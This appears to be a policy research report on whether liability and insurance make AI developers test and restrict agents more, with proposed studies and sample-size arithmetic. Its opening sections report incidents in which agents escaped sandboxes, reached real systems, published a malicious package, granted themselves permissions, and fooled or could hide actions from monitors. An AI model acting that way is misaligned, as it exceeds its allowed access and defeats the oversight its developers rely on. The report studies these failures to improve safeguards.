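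OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might have stopped the June test, which on-call staff let continue after an alert, but only if OpenAI had classed the alert as that severe. OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its main safety document, most of which dates from 2023.

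A second pause followed in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes it to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) instead links it to OpenAI's disclosure, on 25 September, that agents searching federal websites had acted in unexpected ways. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The configuration error therefore seems the better explanation, since the pause started about five days before the disclosure.

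OpenAI used those days to have its own agents attack the systems meant to contain them. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training without internet access, a setup that OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world". This is probably the clearest case so far of a company testing its agents more thoroughly and narrowing their permissions at the same time.

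Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

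### What Anthropic changed

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic has now reported four incidents in which its Claude models got into real systems during cyber evaluations. An outside partner had built the tests and left internet access open by mistake, though the instructions told Claude it had none. In the case that worries Anthropic most, a model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed.

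*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic first responded by halting external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly halting internal ones, and pausing higher-risk training for several weeks. The company then added software that detects when a model is trying to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Before the external evaluations resumed, Anthropic asked outside testers to accept new rules. Under these rules, testers should check before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task can be solved. They should also tell the model which targets and actions are off limits, and monitor it continuously. An insurer could use records to check whether testers followed most of these rules, which makes the rules a useful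 template for policy terms.

Anthropic made some of its largest changes earlier. In April it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to customer data or to the files that contain its models, and it blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewarding cheating. But in this work Anthropic overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

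In a later assessment, Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of behaviour this severe. It has added new tests, including a deliberately faulty exercise with no permitted solution. In that exercise, the model that published the malicious package took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

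The company also checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as not real. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring its models' reasoning, so it could have the same problem.

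In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, ANI reported. Anthropic has also signed an agreement that lets METR read transcripts and interview staff about the four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to any extension. Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but it could legally refuse an extension, so METR depends on its goodwill much as an auditor depends on a client.

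### Whether liability or insurance was the reason

In their August posts, OpenAI and Anthropic gave only safety and security reasons for the changes. But Anthropic discussed liability and insurance in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its planned share offering. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company warned investors of large legal claims if agents cause harm while acting for users. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophe.

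Anthropic already faces some of these costs. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus discloses that insurance for directors is getting more expensive and that insurers didn't pay all of the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given some uncapped indemnities, which should strengthen its incentive to prevent the losses they cover.

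Anthropic's managers know that accidents could be very expensive for the company. But the company doesn't say that this risk led it to run a test or remove a permission, at least in the passages quoted by National Law Review and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports a warning that delaying a release for more testing could hurt the company's competitive position, which gives it a reason to test less.

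This silence is weak evidence against the incentive, because companies use a prospectus to list risks to investors and rarely to explain their engineering decisions. Lawyers would also be unlikely to encourage a company to announce that it had fixed something because it feared a lawsuit.

Still, there are many other explanations. The simplest is that the agents harmed OpenAI itself. They caused an outage in one of its internal services and gained full control of a research cluster, so OpenAI would have wanted better containment even if it could never be liable to Hugging Face.

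Reputation probably mattered too. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any developer could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. The Federal Trade Commission had already sent Anthropic an investigative demand. U.S. Rep. Casar's office told Anthropic in a follow-up letter that nothing in the company's earlier reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

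Employees also applied pressure. By the end of August, many of Anthropic's staff and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for AI companies to coordinate the pace of development.

The share offering is another possible explanation. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, before either company's July disclosures, so it already had a reason to look careful to investors. This explanation overlaps with liability and insurance. Investors will pay less for a company that may face large uninsured claims, and according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, insurers sell specialist policies to the largest AI companies as a way to reassure nervous regulators and investors. A developer might therefore agree to an insurer's tests mainly to support its share price.

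Anthropic's April security work came too early to be a response to the July disclosures or any lawsuit over them, but almost anything else on this list could have prompted it. With only two companies and so many pressures in the same few months, nobody can tell from the public record which pressures led to which changes.

There is even less evidence about ordinary businesses. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Worry about losses may therefore lead companies to use fewer agents before it leads them to test or restrict the ones they have.

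### What to measure

A good study would record four outcomes. The table lists them in the order in which an incentive should affect them.

| Outcome | What to record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of testing | How many distinct kinds of attack the testers tried, whether the agent had its real tools, and how often the vendor retested after changing the model | A large total may consist of near-copies of one attack |
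| Breadth of permissions | The most money the agent could send, or data it could delete, before a person had to approve | Staff may approve without reading |
| Incidents per unit of use | Harmful or unauthorized actions per million tasks | Companies that search harder find more |
| Losses | Money lost by anyone, insured or not | A few large losses dominate the total |

The researchers should compare the permissions in the agent's settings with the log of what it did. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes Anthropic's disclosure that models have been seen "granting themselves permissions they had not been given". The settings alone could therefore make an agent look more restricted than it is.

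Incident counts need to be divided by usage because the use of agents is growing fast. If a vendor's incidents rise from 10 to 20 a year while its agent's tasks rise from one million to four million, the rate of incidents per task has halved. Trout and colleagues plot an index of AI incidents against an index of usage and discuss biases in both.

The number of incidents reported also depends on how each company searches and what it counts. Anthropic found three incidents in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, and came across a fourth only while collecting material for METR. A much wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents. These figures don't show whose agents misbehave more often, because Anthropic counted serious break-ins, OpenAI counted organisations it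 had notified, and neither figure accounts for how much the agents were used.

An insurer could make companies' failure counts comparable by planting harmless, known failures in each company's logs and checking how many the company reports. If one company reports 80% of them and another 40%, the insurer can adjust their counts of real failures to account for the difference.

### How many agents a study needs

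Losses matter most, but they are the hardest outcome to study. To check whether the refund vendor's $60,000 evaluation cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 4% to 2.5%, researchers could spend a year following n insured agents with the evaluation and n without it, then compare the share of each group that suffered a theft.

The difference between the two shares will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.0628/n), where 0.0628 is 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.025 × 0.975. Researchers usually accept a difference as real only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which requires a difference of about 1.96 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard deviations. The true difference here is 0.015, so 0.015 = 2.8 × √(0.0628/n), and n is about 2,200.

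The study therefore needs about 4,400 agents in total. Thefts would affect roughly 88 of the agents without the evaluation and 55 of those with it. With only 1,000 agents in each group, the researchers would miss the effect slightly more than half the time.

A study needs far fewer companies to detect a change in what vendors do. Every row of the table uses the same method, but the figures in the first two rows are invented.

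| Change to detect | Companies or agents needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Vendors that run the evaluation rise from 20% to 40% | About 80 |
| Agents that can pay out over $500 without approval fall from 60% to 40% | About 95 |
| Yearly thefts fall from 4% to 2.5% | About 2,200 |
| Yearly thefts fall from 4% to 3.25%, because only half the vendors offered a discount run the evaluation | About 9,700 |

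The last row is the realistic one for a study of incentives, because a discount can prevent thefts only at vendors that respond to it. The fewer vendors respond, the smaller the effect on thefts. Correlated losses among agents that share a model would make the results vary more, so the study would need even more agents.

The total amount lost is harder to study than the number of thefts. If every theft cost $5 million, the group without the evaluation would lose $440 million and the group with it would lose $275 million. A single extra loss of $200 million in the second group would reverse the result, even though the evaluation had worked.

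Researchers should therefore first measure changes in testing and permissions, then estimate separately how those changes affect harm. For permissions, much of the effect can be calculated with simple arithmetic, as with the $500 limit on refunds. For tests, researchers can attack the agent again with methods the vendor hasn't seen. About 430 independent attempts before the vendor's changes and 430 afterwards would be enough to detect a fall in the attacks' success rate from 10% to 5%, so a single agent can provide useful evidence within days.

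None of this will test Trout's claim that insurance helps most with catastrophes, because there will be too few catastrophes to compare. The best substitute is to record near misses and measure how well developers take precautions that matter only in a catastrophe, such as sealing their sandboxes.

### Discounts assigned at random

The most convincing study would be an experiment run by an insurer. Suppose the insurer covers 320 vendors like the refund vendor, all with a $250,000 deductible and a flat premium, and randomly assigns them to four groups of 80. The first group gets no offer. Vendors in the second group are each offered $30,000 off the premium for running the evaluation, those in the third are offered $70,000 off for running it, and those in the fourth are offered $110,000 off for requiring approval of refunds above $500.

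By the earlier calculations, the evaluation is worth buying only with a discount above $56,250, and the approval step only with one above $90,000. The $30,000 offer should therefore have very little effect, while the two larger ones should work. If many vendors accept $30,000, they probably have other reasons to test, such as customers who ask for it.

The experiment needn't cost the insurer much. If the precautions work as assumed, a $70,000 discount reduces expected claims by $71,250, and a $110,000 discount reduces them by $160,000. American states generally restrict insurers from charging similar customers different prices, so the insurer might have to offer vouchers for free tests instead of discounts. The experiment could include only vendors that already buy insurance, which are probably more careful than other vendors.

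Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will offer large discounts for safer AI. An experiment that supplies the discounts can't test that claim, even if it gets a good result. Researchers could examine the claim cheaply by showing underwriters pairs of invented applications that differ only in the test results or the agent's permissions, and asking them to price each one. The prices might not match what the same underwriters charge real customers, so researchers should compare them with actual policies where they can.

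### Exclusions that arrive at different times

When insurers add AI exclusions, some companies lose silent coverage before others. Comparing them should show whether losing flat-price coverage makes a company more careful. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of 2026, but that few had reached customers. Researchers therefore need to know when an exclusion entered each company's policy, since insurers may file an exclusion long before adding it to a policy, or never add it.

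Customers that renew their policies later in the year provide a natural comparison group for those that renew earlier. If an insurer adds the exclusion to every policy it renews from January, a customer that renews in January loses cover 11 months before one that renews in December. The renewal month was usually set years ago for reasons unrelated to AI. A study of these customers could include many insurers that switched at different times, whereas the Michigan fuel-tank study had only one state that switched.

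Comparing companies with and without an AI exclusion would mislead if insurers impose exclusions mainly on customers they already consider risky, or if those customers switch insurers, as Marsh advises. An exclusion also can't change a company's behavior unless the company notices it. And since general liability policies often didn't cover deleted data or stolen money in the first place, researchers might find no effect because the exclusion took away little coverage. They should look first at companies whose agents control machines, because those agents could cause the physical harm that these policies usually cover.

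### The European cut-off date

Researchers could compare how vendors tested consumer agents released in the months before and after 9 December 2026, the cut-off for the EU's new product liability directive. Agents sold only to businesses would be the comparison group, because the directive gives companies no right to claim. If testing increased for both kinds of agent, something other than the directive was probably responsible.

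The cut-off is less sharp for software because a substantial update may count as a new product, so an agent released in November could come under the new rules by February. Vendors also tend to sell the same agent everywhere and may have prepared early. Some might rush a release to beat the deadline, which would make the earlier products look worse tested than usual. But a surge of releases in early December would show that vendors expected the new liability to cost them something.

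### The Illinois threshold

In principle, researchers could compare frontier developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold for Illinois's audits with those just below it, since the two groups should be similar in most other ways.

Hardly any developers are close to the threshold for compulsory audits. If three were just above it and three just below, and all three audited developers tested more than any of the others, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in 20. Any weaker result would be easy to dismiss. A fast-growing developer below the threshold may also be preparing for its first audit already, which would reduce the difference between the groups. Detailed case studies would be more useful, though they too would provide evidence about compulsory audits rather than about liability.

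### Scores checked against later claims

Insurers that test agents before selling a policy could record every score and compare the scores with later claims. If agents in the worst quarter of scores have no more claims per million tasks than those in the best quarter, insurers shouldn't base discounts on the scores. This study would cost little because insurers already collect most of the data, but they would have to pool it to get enough claims.

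Test scores could appear not to predict claims even when they do, because insurers turn away the agents with the worst scores and other vendors fix the problems that the tests revealed. The riskiest agents therefore disappear from the data before they can cause a claim. Insurers could reduce this problem by recording the scores of rejected applicants and asking about their losses a year later. They should also retest agents after repairs and use the newer score.

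A score that predicted claims perfectly would let an insurer charge accurately for risk. The experiment with discounts would still be needed to test whether vendors respond, and so whether insurance makes anyone safer.

### Signs of success that could mislead

The number of certificates issued will probably be the first figure anyone publishes, and it could rise without any change in how companies test agents. Random retests, suggested earlier for AIUC's certificates, would help expose this, especially if the testers also checked how permissions changed between inspections.

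A fall in reported incidents is just as ambiguous. Suppose a company reports 100 incidents one year and 60 the next. If it detected and reported 80% of its incidents in the first year but only 48% in the second, 125 incidents occurred each year. This could easily happen if lawyers start to discourage written reports when premiums begin to depend on them.

Good defence lawyers can reduce claims without preventing any thefts, so researchers should measure victims' losses rather than rely on the lower claims that insurers may also cite. They should record how much insurers and vendors spend on lawyers and how much they spend on tests.

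Finally, insurance may only shift risk to uninsured companies. Suppose that of 1,000 insured vendors, 900 have a 2% yearly chance of a serious failure and 100 have a 22% chance, for an average of 40 failures a year, or 4%. If insurers refuse to renew the riskiest 100, the rate among insured vendors falls to 2%, but there are still 40 failures a year if those 100 keep operating without insurance. The victims of 22 of those failures may then have nobody who can pay. Any study therefore has to keep following companies after they lose their cover.

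### Results that would count against the incentive

The case for insurance would be much weaker if vendors turned down a discount larger than the cost of the precaution, or if they accepted the discount and ran the evaluation but new attacks succeeded as often as before. If underwriters quoted the same price for a well-tested agent and a badly tested one, Schwarcz and Wolff would be right about the insurers, though companies that pay for losses themselves might still respond to liability.

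The strongest evidence against liability as an incentive would be that companies newly exposed to liability change their contracts, hire lawyers or leave a market, but don't test their agents more or tighten their permissions. Finding that companies that can't be sued improved just as much as companies that can would also count against it. Customers and reputation would then be the more likely cause, as they seem to have been when Replit changed its defaults within days.

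A small study that finds no effect on losses would be weak evidence for or against a benefit. With 200 agents in each group, the margin of error on the difference in yearly theft rates would be about 3.5 percentage points, more than twice the benefit the study was meant to detect.
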